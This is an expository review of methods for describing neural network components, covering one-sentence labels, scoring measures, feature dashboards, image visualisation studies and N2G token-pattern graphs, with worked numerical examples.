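# Describing Neural Network Components with Examples, Rules, Structured Languages and Programs

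## Network components and what a description of one must do

Training a neural network sets millions or billions of numbers without assigning a meaning to any of them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the network's internals to work out what those numbers do, usually by dividing the network into small components and describing each one separately. Most of these descriptions are prose labels, a few words or a sentence of English written by a language model. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) gives "legal clauses" as a typical example. Researchers have also described components with sets of examples, logical formulas, decision trees, small formal languages and executable programs. Whether any of these is better than a sentence depends on what the description needs to do.

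### Tokens, neurons, heads and features

Software splits text into tokens before a language model processes it. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or even part of a character. In the small model that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied in *Towards Monosemanticity*, the Arabic letter ث is two tokens. At each token, a component produces a number called its activation. The component "fires" when its activation is above zero or above a threshold that the researcher picks. In an image network, a component can have an activation for each region of the image.

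A neuron is in a feed-forward layer, a part of the model that processes each token separately. The layer multiplies the token's internal vector by a table of weights and passes each result through a simple nonlinear function to get one neuron's activation. In the model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Researchers call a neuron with such unrelated triggers polysemantic.

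At each token, an attention head assigns weights to the tokens so far and copies information from those with large weights to the current one. Feldhus and Kopf mention heads that attend to the neighbouring token and heads that copy from earlier in the passage. A head has a weight for every pair of tokens, so one number per token does not capture it. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) leaves heads out of its framework for grading descriptions.

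Polysemantic neurons are common enough that much recent work describes something else, the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The idea behind it is superposition: a network may represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. An SAE is a small second network that researchers train to undo the mixing. It takes a vector x of internal activations and computes

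f = ReLU(Ex + b) and x̂ = Df + c

Here E and D are matrices of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared error between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the size of f, so that x̂ comes close to x while nearly all entries of f are zero. Each column of D is a direction, and a feature is one of these directions together with its activation, the matching entry of f. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual number of features as 16,384 to 262,144, with under one percent active on any input. Its examples include a feature that fires on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", and one that fires on misspellings such as "freind" and "recieve".

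Features are easier to label than neurons. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model labeled 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then tried to predict their activations from the labels. Its predictions were significantly better for the features. But even perfect descriptions of every feature can miss part of what a layer does. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) replaced the real activations in one layer of Pythia-70M, a small open model, with the SAE's reconstruction. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40. An SAE may also split one concept among several features, which is a reason to describe families of features together.

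### How a one-sentence label is made

The usual procedure for describing components goes back to OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which covered all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. An explainer model writes a label for a component of the subject model (the model being studied), and a simulator tries to predict the component's activations from the label alone.

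Cunningham and colleagues applied the procedure to SAE features. They ran the subject model on 50,000 fragments of web text, each 64 tokens long, and rescaled the feature's activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10. They took the 20 fragments with the strongest activations, showed five of them to GPT-4 with the number for each token, and asked when the feature fires. GPT-3.5 then used GPT-4's answer, the label, to predict the activation at every token of ten new fragments, five strongly activating and five random. The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and real activations. It is 1 for a perfect positive linear relation, 0 for no linear relation, and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls. The label "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and a label about the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55.

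Most neuron labels score poorly by this standard. OpenAI found just over 1,000 neurons with labels that scored at least 0.8, about a third of one percent, and acknowledged that some neurons may behave in ways that no short description can capture.

Later versions changed how labels are tested more than how they are written. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) treats a label as a yes-or-no classifier, on the grounds that a feature is inactive on almost all text and the label mainly needs to identify where it fires. In the paper's detection test, a scorer model reads the label and decides whether a whole snippet activates the feature. In its fuzzing test, certain tokens in the snippet are marked, and the scorer decides whether the marks are in the right place. Writing labels this way costs about $200 per million features.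 In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one model is still prompted for a single sentence, and a second model still predicts the feature's firing from that sentence and a text excerpt. Labels are typically 10 to 20 tokens long, according to *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

### Format, method and score

The format of such a label is the kind of object it is, in this case a sentence. The method that produces the sentence can change without changing the format. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes MAIA, an agent for image networks that generates and edits its own test pictures, checks the activations and plans further experiments. Its final output is still an English description.

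The format can also change while the method stays the same. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) kept the standard procedure but had the explainer answer in a small formal language. For one feature, the English label was a 17-word sentence about the sequence 54 and "a year, time, or numeric reference frequently associated with events". The formal version contains only the exact string "54". This kind of comparison isolates the effect of the format, whereas comparing a program that an agent wrote after an hour of experiments with a sentence that a model wrote from five snippets would mix the effects of format and method.

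A description's score is distinct from the description and depends on much besides it. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined stored fuzzing tests on Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their labels. In 91% of the snippets on which a feature fired, the strongest activation was on the middle one of 17 tokens. Chen wrote a rule that ignores the label and answers yes whenever the middle token is marked. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on firing and non-firing snippets, was 0.979, against 0.838 for the language models that read the labels. However, Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the software's code, and if the marks on non-firing snippets were placed at random, the rule would score 0.880, which is not clearly better than the language models. The language models also showed no sign of using the shortcut. Still, a high score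 on such a test is little evidence that a label is good until someone has checked how well one can do without the label.

A description's score also depends on which examples are sampled. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) rescored the same features with different texts, explainers and wordings. The random draw of examples accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia-160M, and the type of SAE for less than 7%. A difference in scores between two formats is therefore weak evidence that one is better unless both were tested on the same items. A low score is also hard to interpret because, as Kim and colleagues point out, the label may be poor or the feature may have no coherent pattern to describe.

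### Four criteria, and a label that fails them

Four criteria are enough to compare formats: precision, coverage, testability and readability. A description is precise if the component fires where the description predicts it will. Its coverage is how much of the component's activity it accounts for. A format's coverage of a model is the share of the model's components it can describe well. A description is testable if anyone can use it to make a definite prediction about a new text and check that prediction against the component. It is readable if a person who has read it can anticipate what the component will do, which takes more than easy words.

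GPT-4 wrote the label "actions performed by a subject or object" for one of Cunningham and colleagues' features. The label is imprecise because nearly every English sentence contains an action that a subject performs, while an SAE feature is inactive on most text, so anyone who took the label literally would predict activation far too often. The label is also hard to test. In "The dog chased the ball", one reader would mark "chased", another would add "dog", and it is hard to say what an action performed by an object would be. If the prediction failed, nobody could tell whether the label was wrong or the reader had misapplied it. Although its words are simple, the label is not readable in the sense that matters here, because it would not help a person write a sentence that activates the feature or a similar sentence that does not.

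The label's coverage is no better. Its simulation score was −0.11, so predictions from the label accounted for none of the feature's activity. The test used only 640 tokens, with GPT-3.5 as the simulator, which may partly explain the low score.

A vivid label can be inadequate just because it leaves out much of what a feature responds to. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is called "Golden Gate Bridge" after its strongest examples, but the forum post *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the time the feature fires, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. This is partly due to the choice of examples. Paulo and colleagues found that an explainer given only the strongest examples tends to write a concise, specific label that misses the rest of the feature's range. When they sampled evenly across the range, some labels became too broad to mean much. A one-sentence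 label that covers more of the range is often less precise.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose a feature fires on 10 of 100 tokens, and a rule meant to describe it predicts firing on 20, 8 of them correctly.

| | Feature fires | Feature silent | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule predicts firing | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Rule predicts silence | 2 | 78 | 80 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Precision is the share of predicted firings that are real, 8/20 = 0.40. Recall, the simplest measure of coverage, is the share of real firings that the rule predicts, 8/10 = 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.40 × 0.80 / (0.40 + 0.80) = 0.53, which is closer to the lower number than an ordinary average would be. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of tokens on which the rule predicts firing and the feature fires, divided by the number on which at least one of these happens, 8/(10 + 20 − 8)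 = 0.36. Accuracy would mislead here, because the rule is right on 86 of 100 tokens, while a rule that never predicted firing would be right on 90.

Oikarinen and colleagues show why neither precision nor recall is enough on its own to score a label. Their imaginary neuron fires on pets, and the test set has two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "dog" has perfect precision but a recall of 0.67, while "animal" has perfect recall but a precision of 0.5. Only "pet" has an intersection over union (IoU) of 1. They then tested 18 measures by replacing a correct label with versions that were too narrow or too broad and checking whether the score fell. Five measures passed, including F1, IoU and correlation.

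Real components are rarely this tidy, because activations vary in strength. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature that fires on Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, so the description "Arabic script" has a recall of 0.81, which they call specificity. Arabic's share is 25% among tokens that barely activate the feature and 98% among those that activate it strongly, so recall depends heavily on the activation threshold. Precision is below 1 because the feature does not fire on the common prefix "al-", where a different feature fires.

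When a description predicts amounts of activation, R² is a stricter measure than correlation. It equals 1 minus the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared differences between the activations and their mean. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the mean. In the example above, with firing counted as 1 and silence as 0, the squared errors add up to 14 and the squared differences from the mean to 9, so R² is 1 − 14/9 = −0.56, although the correlation is 0.50. The rule picks out roughly the right tokens, but its predictions of 1 and 0 are far too extreme. If it predicted the true firing rates instead, 0.4 on its 20 tokens and 0.025 on the others, R² would rise to 0.25, the square of the correlation.

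All these measures compare a description with a component's activations and leave out what the rest of the network does with them. A substitution test replaces the component's activations inside the running model with those the description predicts. Atkinson and Feucht give OpenAI's version, which has the same form as R². The score is 1 minus the change in the model's output under this substitution divided by the change when the component's average activation is used instead. The test takes a lot of compute, and OpenAI mostly relied on correlation, which it had found to be a reasonable proxy. OpenAI's example of what correlation can miss is a neuron that fires on full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences, and the label "full stops" would score equally well in both cases.

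## Activating examples and feature dashboards

A researcher can describe a component by showing the texts or images that activate it instead of summarising it in a sentence. These examples count as a description because a reader can generalise from them to predict how the component will respond to a new input. Most prose labels are also based on such examples.

### A dashboard, panel by panel

A feature dashboard is a web page that shows examples and statistics for one feature. Neuronpedia began by crowdsourcing explanations of neurons and then switched to hosting dashboards, according to *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research*. Users can now search more than 50 million features and other directions on Neuronpedia, and its *Introduction* also lists 8.6 million neurons from ten models.

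A typical Neuronpedia page covers feature 6275 of an SAE with 46,080 features, applied to the internal state of GPT-2 Small at layer 6. GPT-3.5 labeled the feature "web URLs". According to the page's settings panel, the data come from 12,288 passages of 128 tokens each, about 1.6 million tokens, from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The feature is active on 0.588% of tokens, or about 9,200 in a sample of that size.

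The top activations panel ranks passages by their strongest activation and shades each token by how strongly the feature fires there. The shading lets a reader tell a feature that fires on a web address from one that fires on the word before it. It can also show that a label fits poorly. *Follow the Features* (2026), a study of how to fine-tune language models with less data, looked up a feature that Neuronpedia labels "numbers after quotes". In the top examples, the feature fired strongly on spaces before numbers and on the apostrophes in "Let's" and "It's". Readers also need enough surrounding text. When five PhD students tried a similar tool in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), some snippets were too short for them to work out the concept.

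Reading all 9,200 activations is impractical, and the twenty strongest are only about 0.2% of them. The activation histogram, which plots the number of tokens at each activation level, helps a reader judge how unusual those twenty are. If the top examples reach 40 and nearly all other activations are below 5, the examples come from a small tail. But the histogram contains no text, so it cannot show whether the weak activations have the same cause as the strong ones. In the Arabic-script feature that Bricken and colleagues studied, most of the weak activations have a different cause.

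Some displays therefore add examples from the weaker ranges. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* gave its explainer models up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quartile of the nonzero activations, each with up to 32 tokens of preceding text. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* gave its explainer some of the highest-activating documents, some of the lowest, and some on which the feature did not fire. The documents on which it did not fire provide a contrast that a ranked list of activating examples lacks.

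Two further panels list the output tokens that the feature most strongly promotes and suppresses. To find them, the software multiplies the feature's direction by the weights that convert the model's final internal vector into a score for every possible next token, then lists the tokens with the largest positive and negative results. For the "web URLs" feature, the most promoted tokens include the country endings of web addresses "nz" (1.57), "mx" (1.37), "uk", "au" and "ca", as well as "wordpress", "Retrieved" and "Accessed". This list is more informative than the label because it suggests that the feature helps the model complete an address or a reference to a web page. The suppressed tokens, such as "sway", "bour" and "rhy", have nothing obvious in common. The calculation skips all the layers between the feature and the output, so it captures only the feature's direct effect.

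The output tokens sometimes seem to contradict the label. For another GPT-2 Small feature on Neuronpedia, two models wrote the labels "proper nouns referring to individuals" and "mentions of historical figures and their affiliations", yet nine of the ten most promoted tokens contain a closing bracket. The labels and the tokens could both be right if the feature fires on names inside brackets, where a closing bracket is likely to come next. A reader can check this guess by typing new text into the box on the feature page and seeing the activations. Every feature page has this box, as Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* explains.

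A feature of Google's Gemma 2 9B is an easier case. The ten tokens it promotes most, as listed on its Neuronpedia page, are all forms or fragments of the word "dashboard", and it is active on only 0.003% of tokens. That is around a hundred tokens in a sample of 3.1 million, few enough for a person to read every one.

Dashboards also list similar features, with similarity usually measured by the cosine similarity of the two features' directions, which is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. Kim and colleagues note that a high value can mean that the SAE has split a single concept. The participants in the PhD students' pilot wanted to see all the features that fire on a given text, which a page about a single feature cannot show.

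The label at the top of the page often summarizes the panels below it. In Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* method, the explainer model gets 24 tokens around the strongest activation in each example, plus the ten output tokens that the feature promotes most. Labels save people from reading the examples, but Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* acknowledges that they are often inaccurate. One feature on Neuronpedia has three labels. The first is "programming code" and the second is about the Python language. The third, which looks like an explainer's mistake that nobody has removed, describes four separate neurons: one for words ending in "-ing", one for acute medical conditions, one for expressions of togetherness and one for descriptive terms.

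Neuronpedia's *python-code* label type is for neurons of a sparse model trained on Python code. Despite the name, the labels are ordinary phrases, such as "closing parenthesis followed by colon", rather than programs.

### Experiments with images

Researchers who study image networks have long used feature visualisation, which generates synthetic images that activate a component, as an alternative to real examples. The software starts with an image of random noise, calculates how each pixel affects the component's activation, changes the pixels slightly to increase it, and repeats this many times. Without constraints, this tends to produce more noise, so researchers add rules that favour natural-looking images. The main argument for synthetic images is that they isolate what causes a component to activate. Photographs of dogs' eyes usually contain dogs' faces as well, so photographs may not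 show which of the two a component responds to.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether such images help people predict activations in Inception V1, an image classifier from the mid-2010s. Each component was a feature map, a single detector that the network applies across the whole image. Participants saw reference images that strongly or weakly activated a feature map, then chose which of two new photographs they thought would activate it strongly. The reference images were photographs in some trials and synthetic images in others. Ten people took part in the first experiment and 23 in the second.

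Participants were right 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with synthetic images, where chance was 50%. They were also more confident with photographs, and about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly. With no reference images they were close to chance, and with a single one they were right 73% of the time for a photograph and 65% for a synthetic image. Experts did no better than lay people, and feature maps that researchers had picked for their clarity were not significantly easier than random ones.

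The 92% is an upper estimate of how well examples work. Borowski and colleagues wanted the best possible performance, so they chose one test photograph with a very high activation and one with a very low activation. The test gives little evidence about intermediate cases. It may also favour natural reference photographs, because the test images came from the same dataset.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) followed up with a harder task, and the advantage of photographs disappeared. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a grey or coloured square over a different part. In one copy they placed the square where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit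 more strongly. To do so reliably, they needed to know which part of the picture mattered, not just what kind of picture it was.

The experiment had 323 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and more than 12,000 trials. Each participant saw one of five sets of references: nine synthetic images, nine photographs, a mixture, photographs with everything but one patch blurred, or nothing. Accuracy was 60% with no references, 66 to 67% with the natural, mixed and blurred ones, and 67 to 68% with synthetic images. Synthetic images therefore helped slightly, but about as much as the alternatives. People did better than chance even without references, presumably because they guessed that the main object in a photograph matters more than the background. Two of the experimenters did the task and scored in the same range, so carelessness among paid participants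 does not explain the low accuracy. Zimmermann and colleagues also repeated part of the 2020 experiment online and again found that photographs helped more than synthetic images in that setup.

These results come from one old classifier and one visualisation method from 2017, and newer methods do better. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reused the covered-square task with 174 people and found that those who saw images from a later method, MACO, were more accurate than those who saw the 2017 kind. *VITAL* (2025) reports a study with 58 people in which its synthetic images were easier to understand than those of earlier methods. For neurons inside the network, participants judged the synthetic images by how well they matched photographs that strongly activated the neuron, so real examples were the standard. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023)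 compared many vision models and found that neither model size, dataset size, architecture nor training scheme made individual units easier for people to understand.

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) reports the most worrying result for top examples. It tested them on atypical images, which strongly activate a feature but which the network represents quite differently from the feature's top examples. Participants chose which of two further images, both similar to the atypical one, would also activate the feature. They were right 50.3% of the time with no explanation and 55.9% with top examples, with standard errors of about 5 points, so it is unclear whether the examples helped at all. Accentuation, which edits the atypical image itself to exaggerate whatever activates the feature, gave 58.4%. The task differs from Borowski's in several ways, so the drop from 92% can't be attributed to the atypical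 images alone, but it is consistent with top examples showing only the typical images that activate a feature.

Vision researchers have since moved on to SAE features. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people each looked at five top images for two features, one for leafless branches and one for bodies of water, with the activation printed on each patch. They then estimated the activation of all 16 patches in ten other images, which is harder than choosing between two pictures. However, the two features were among the most strongly activating, and the researchers discarded responses from people who described both features very vaguely or not at all. The study therefore covers clear features and people who had already found a pattern in them.

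### Examples from language models

Paulo and Belrose (2025) argue in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* that examples are enough to judge whether a feature is interpretable. They count a feature as interpretable if a person can grasp its meaning intuitively and so tell activating texts from others, even if no one can put that meaning into words.

Paulo and Belrose use an intruder task. For each feature, they take four texts that activate it with similar strength and one that does not, each 32 tokens long, and ask which is the odd one out. The four activating texts are marked where the feature fires, and the fifth is marked on random tokens. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 56 features from SAEs on SmolLM2 135M, a small open model, and averaged 65%, with 78% on the strongest activations. Their accuracy was above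 80% for a third of the features and below 30% for one in seven.

For many features, then, a person who has seen four examples can spot a fifth text that does not belong, without a label. However, the testers knew the field and had designed the task. The random marks may also reveal the intruder, since a mark in an arbitrary place can look wrong even to someone who doesn't know what the other four texts have in common. This would resemble the shortcut that Chen found in fuzzing tests. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the same features had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores, and people did better than the model on most features, so the model was probably not relying on patterns that people cannot see.

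Paulo and Belrose also used the task to check whether a feature means the same thing at different strengths. All five texts now activated the feature, but the intruder came from a different tenth of the activation range. If features switched on and off for one concept, the intruder would be indistinguishable from the other texts. Llama 3.1 70B found it 51% of the time when the other four texts came from the strongest tenth and the intruder from the weakest. With the ranges swapped, it found the intruder about 13% of the time, below the 20% expected by chance. For many features, strong examples differ systematically from weak ones, so a dashboard that shows only strong examples describes the feature only partially.

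In *SAEExplainer* (2026), three human annotators read a written label and chose which of two similar texts activated the feature. They averaged 43.67 out of 50 with labels from the paper's own method and 31.67 with labels from a rival method, Activation Oracles, while guessing would average 25. These scores are not comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 65%, which came from a choice among five. Boggust and colleagues also ran a user study, but it compared English labels with semantic regexes. To settle whether a label adds anything, an experiment could give one group only the examples and another only the label, using the same features and test texts.

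### The interpretability illusion

The examples on a dashboard depend on the corpus that the software searched. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) studied neurons in BERT, Google's 2018 language model, and found that a neuron may appear to encode one simple concept when it encodes something far more complex. A neuron's top examples from one dataset can suggest a pattern that its top examples from another dataset contradict.

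Suppose a neuron responds to sentences that contain a date. Its top examples might all be about births in a collection of biographies, and all about upcoming matches in a collection of sports reports. A person who saw only one of these lists would be confident in a label that doesn't fit the other.

The paper attributes the illusion partly to common text corpora, which contain only a small slice of the sentences people could write, and partly to the geometry of BERT's internal space. Sentences with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors there, so the sentences furthest in any given direction are likely to be close to one another. A reader will then find a theme in them even if the direction as a whole has none. The illusion also arises for linear combinations of neurons, so choosing a better direction than a single neuron does not automatically remove it.

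SAE features are also directions, but unlike BERT's neurons they are inactive on nearly all text, and the illusion may be weaker for them. A dashboard that uses a single corpus cannot show whether it is. The GPT-2 Small pages above use only OpenWebText. The page for the "dashboard" feature uses a version of the Pile, a large collection of documents, although the model is a version of Gemma that Google tuned to follow instructions in a chat. One remedy is to show top examples from several datasets side by side, and the 2021 paper recommends testing hypotheses on more than one dataset.

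The phrase "interpretability illusion" has since also been used for a claim unrelated to the choice of examples, that experiments that edit part of a network's internal state can mislead researchers about what that part does. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute this claim in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*.

### What examples leave out

Even with more corpora, a list of activating texts does not show where a feature stops firing. If a hundred snippets all contain the word "dashboard", a reader still cannot tell whether the feature would fire on "control panel", or on a car's dashboard if no car appeared in the sample. To find the boundary, a reader needs near misses, which are texts that resemble the examples but do not activate the feature. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* included some in its tests of labels by choosing texts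 on which the feature was inactive but another feature with a similar direction fired.

Exceptions are just as hard to see from activating examples. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) generated new texts similar to a feature's activating examples and checked whether the feature fired on them. It found eight features with interpretability scores above 0.9 that fired on none of the new texts. For three of them, the generated texts may be at fault because they began immediately with the words that should have triggered the feature. For the other five, the activating examples appear to share a clear pattern that is not sufficient to activate the feature. Activating examples alone would not reveal this, and they cannot easily show a rule that depends on a token being absent, as some rules for attention heads do.

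Examples also give evidence about a feature's inputs, not its effects. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) points out that interpretations of SAE features rest entirely on activations over large text samples, and that these activations are in principle independent of the feature's influence on the model's behavior. The lists of promoted tokens give some evidence about effects. The strongest activations may also account for only a small share of a component's causal effect, in which case the most prominent examples would be the least representative.

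One argument for examples is that every other format adds somebody's guess to the data. Kim and colleagues describe explainer models as prone to writing unfaithful labels, and Paulo and Belrose object that generating labels introduces prompts and settings that are likely to change the scores. An example can't be wrong in this way, because it records how strongly the feature fired on a token. The mismatch in *Follow the Features* was found only because the examples could be compared with the label.

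The reply is right about what an example records, but it understates how much choice goes into the display. Somebody decides which corpus to search, how many texts to show, which part of the activation range to take them from and how much context to include, and the results above show that most of these choices matter. The reader also still has to guess what the texts have in common. Paulo and Belrose found a correlation of 0.87 between two people's intruder scores on 40 features, but this shows only that the two found the same features easy or hard. Both could pick out the intruder every time while having different ideas of what the other four texts had in common, and they might then disagree about whether the next text fits.

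## Token-pattern graphs

Readers of activating examples have to guess what the texts have in common. A token-pattern graph expresses such a guess in a form that software can run, as a set of short token sequences that each end in a token on which the component should fire. The main method for building these graphs is N2G, which *Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) applies to every neuron of a small language model. N2G produces the description without an explainer model, though a small language model helps with one step.

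### From texts to a graph

N2G starts with the training texts that activate a neuron most strongly, each 1,024 tokens long. In each text it finds the token with the highest activation, called the pivot. Later tokens cannot affect the pivot's activation in this kind of model, so the only question is how much of the preceding text the neuron needs. N2G begins with the pivot alone and adds tokens on its left, one at a time, until

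a(short) / a(full) ≥ 0.5

Here a(full) is the pivot's activation in the full text and a(short) its activation in the shortened one.

One neuron in the paper fires on "except" after words such as "everyone". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a training text contains "The hotel welcomed everyone except journalists" and that the activation on "except" is 4.0. If "except" alone gives 0.6, the ratio to the original activation is 0.15, which is too low. If "everyone except" gives 3.2, the ratio is 0.8, so N2G keeps those two tokens and discards the rest.

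The method then measures how much the pivot's activation depends on each remaining token:

importance = 1 − a(masked) / a(original)

a(original) is the pivot's activation in the shortened text, and a(masked) is its activation after a meaningless padding token replaces the token in question. If masking "everyone" cuts the activation from 3.2 to 0.4, its importance is 1 − 0.4/3.2 = 0.875. An importance near 0 means that almost any other token would do as well. The formula and a recommended threshold of 0.75 come from an earlier version of the paper, *N2G* (2023). In the later version the fraction is upside down, which would give the most important tokens large negative scores and contradicts the explanation beside it.

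Ten or twenty texts contain only a few of the contexts that would activate a neuron, so N2G next looks for more. DistilBERT, a small model that predicts a missing word from the text on both sides, proposes replacements for each important token before the pivot. For "everyone" it might propose "everybody" or "nobody". N2G runs each variant through the subject model and keeps it if the pivot's activation is at least half its value in the shortened original, which here means at least 1.6. Since the pivot never changes, this step finds new contexts but no new activating tokens.

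Finally, N2G stores all the sequences in a trie, a tree in which sequences that start the same way share a branch. It stores them backwards, so the activating tokens form the top layer and the context tokens are below them. An unimportant token becomes an "ignore" node, which matches any single token. Each sequence finishes with an end node that holds the pivot's activation divided by the neuron's highest activation in the training data. If that maximum is 4.0, the end node for "everyone except" holds 3.2/4.0 = 0.8.

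### One prediction by hand

To predict activations for "They invited everyone except Tom", the software looks up each token in the top layer of the trie. Only "except" is there, so the predicted activation for every other token is 0. The software then steps back one token from "except" and checks whether "everyone" is among the context nodes below "except". It finds "everyone" followed by an end node, so it predicts 0.8 for "except". If several sequences matched, the software would predict the highest value among them.

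For "everyone in the office except Tom", the software finds "except", steps back to "office", and stops without a match. A match would need a stored sequence with exactly three ignore nodes between "everyone" and "except". The neuron may well fire here, but the graph predicts no activation unless a training text had the same spacing.

N2G shows people a simplified drawing of the trie, made by removing the ignore nodes and merging identical tokens at each depth. Without the ignore nodes, a reader can't tell whether "everyone" must come right before "except" or several tokens earlier. Merging can also suggest sequences that the trie does not contain. If the trie holds "A B X" and "C B Y", the drawing connects a single B to A, C, X and Y, so "A B Y" looks like a valid path. The scores below are for the trie, and a person who predicted firings from the drawing would usually predict more of them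 than the trie does.

### How well the graphs predict

Foote and colleagues tested N2G on a model with six layers of 3,072 neurons each, trained on the Pile. The model is a favourable case because it uses SoLU, an activation function that discourages many neurons from firing at once and so tends to produce neurons with a single meaning. For each neuron, they took the 20 most strongly activating texts, built a graph from ten, and tested it on the other ten. A neuron counted as firing on a token if its activation was above half its maximum. Building all the graphs took about 48 hours, or roughly nine seconds per neuron, on one Tesla T4, a modest graphics processor.

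They compared the graphs with two simple lookup tables built from the same ten training texts. The token lookup stores the highest activation seen for each token and ignores context. The n-gram lookup also stores the five tokens before it and predicts firing only if all of them match. The results below come from the later version of the paper, which averages over all neurons in each layer. The columns are the model's six layers, from first to last.

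| Method and measure | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N2G graph, precision | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| N2G graph, recall | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| N2G graph, F1 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Token lookup, precision | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Token lookup, recall | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
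| Token lookup, F1 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| n-gram lookup, precision | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| n-gram lookup, recall | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| n-gram lookup, F1 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

F1 here is the average of the neurons' individual F1 scores, so it is lower than the harmonic mean of the average precision and recall above it. The earlier version's table covers only 50 random neurons per layer and has somewhat higher F1 scores, from 0.74 in layer 0 to 0.42 in layer 5.

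The graphs have the best F1 in every layer, and most of their advantage over the token lookup is in precision, so the context they record is useful. But by layer 5, more than 60% of the firings they predict are wrong. Foote and colleagues attribute the decline to later neurons responding to more abstract concepts, which many different tokens can express.

The precision figures are probably optimistic, because every test text is among the twenty that activate the neuron most strongly. Each contains at least one strong activation, whereas most ordinary texts contain none. On ordinary text, the same graph would have fewer real activations to find but just as many chances to predict false ones. The test also treats weaker activations as no activation, so it doesn't show what causes them.

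### Searching and comparing neurons

Graphs have a clear advantage over sentences because software can search and compare them without interpreting any English. Foote and colleagues searched all 18,432 graphs for neurons with the same token both as context and as an activating token. They found a neuron that activates on apparently unrelated tokens as long as they belong to a repeated sequence, such as "ab" followed later by "ab". Searching raw examples would be much less useful, because a 1,024-token text contains hundreds of tokens irrelevant to the neuron.

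They also compared every pair of neurons and found 60 pairs that shared more than 90% of both their context tokens and their activating tokens. One pair, a neuron in layer 1 and another in layer 4, had identical graphs. Comparing prose labels would require judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. However, exact overlap will miss neurons that have the same function but whose top texts contain different words.

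The shape of a graph can also show patterns that are hard to see in a list of snippets. One neuron's graph has three unconnected pieces, for a Dutch phrase, a Swedish phrase, and variations on the English "a fun, over the top". A one-sentence label would have to list all three or leave some out. Another neuron's graph narrows to the token "out", which must be present for the neuron to fire, although the neuron does not fire on that token.

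### What exact tokens miss

N2G works better for neurons that respond to syntax, such as import statements in Python or Go, than for neurons that respond to meaning. Its nodes match exact tokens, so a graph that contains "everyone" does not match "all the guests" unless a training text or DistilBERT supplied those tokens. One layer 3 neuron responds to software licensing, and its graph of licence wording is long and intricate. Foote and colleagues suggest matching tokens by similarity of meaning instead. Semantic regexes, the formal language of Boggust and colleagues, do something similar with categories of meaning.

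The repetition neuron shows a related limit. A trie can list particular repeated sequences, but it has no node for "the same token as before". Readers of the graph inferred the general rule, but the graph itself would predict nothing for a repeated sequence it had not stored.

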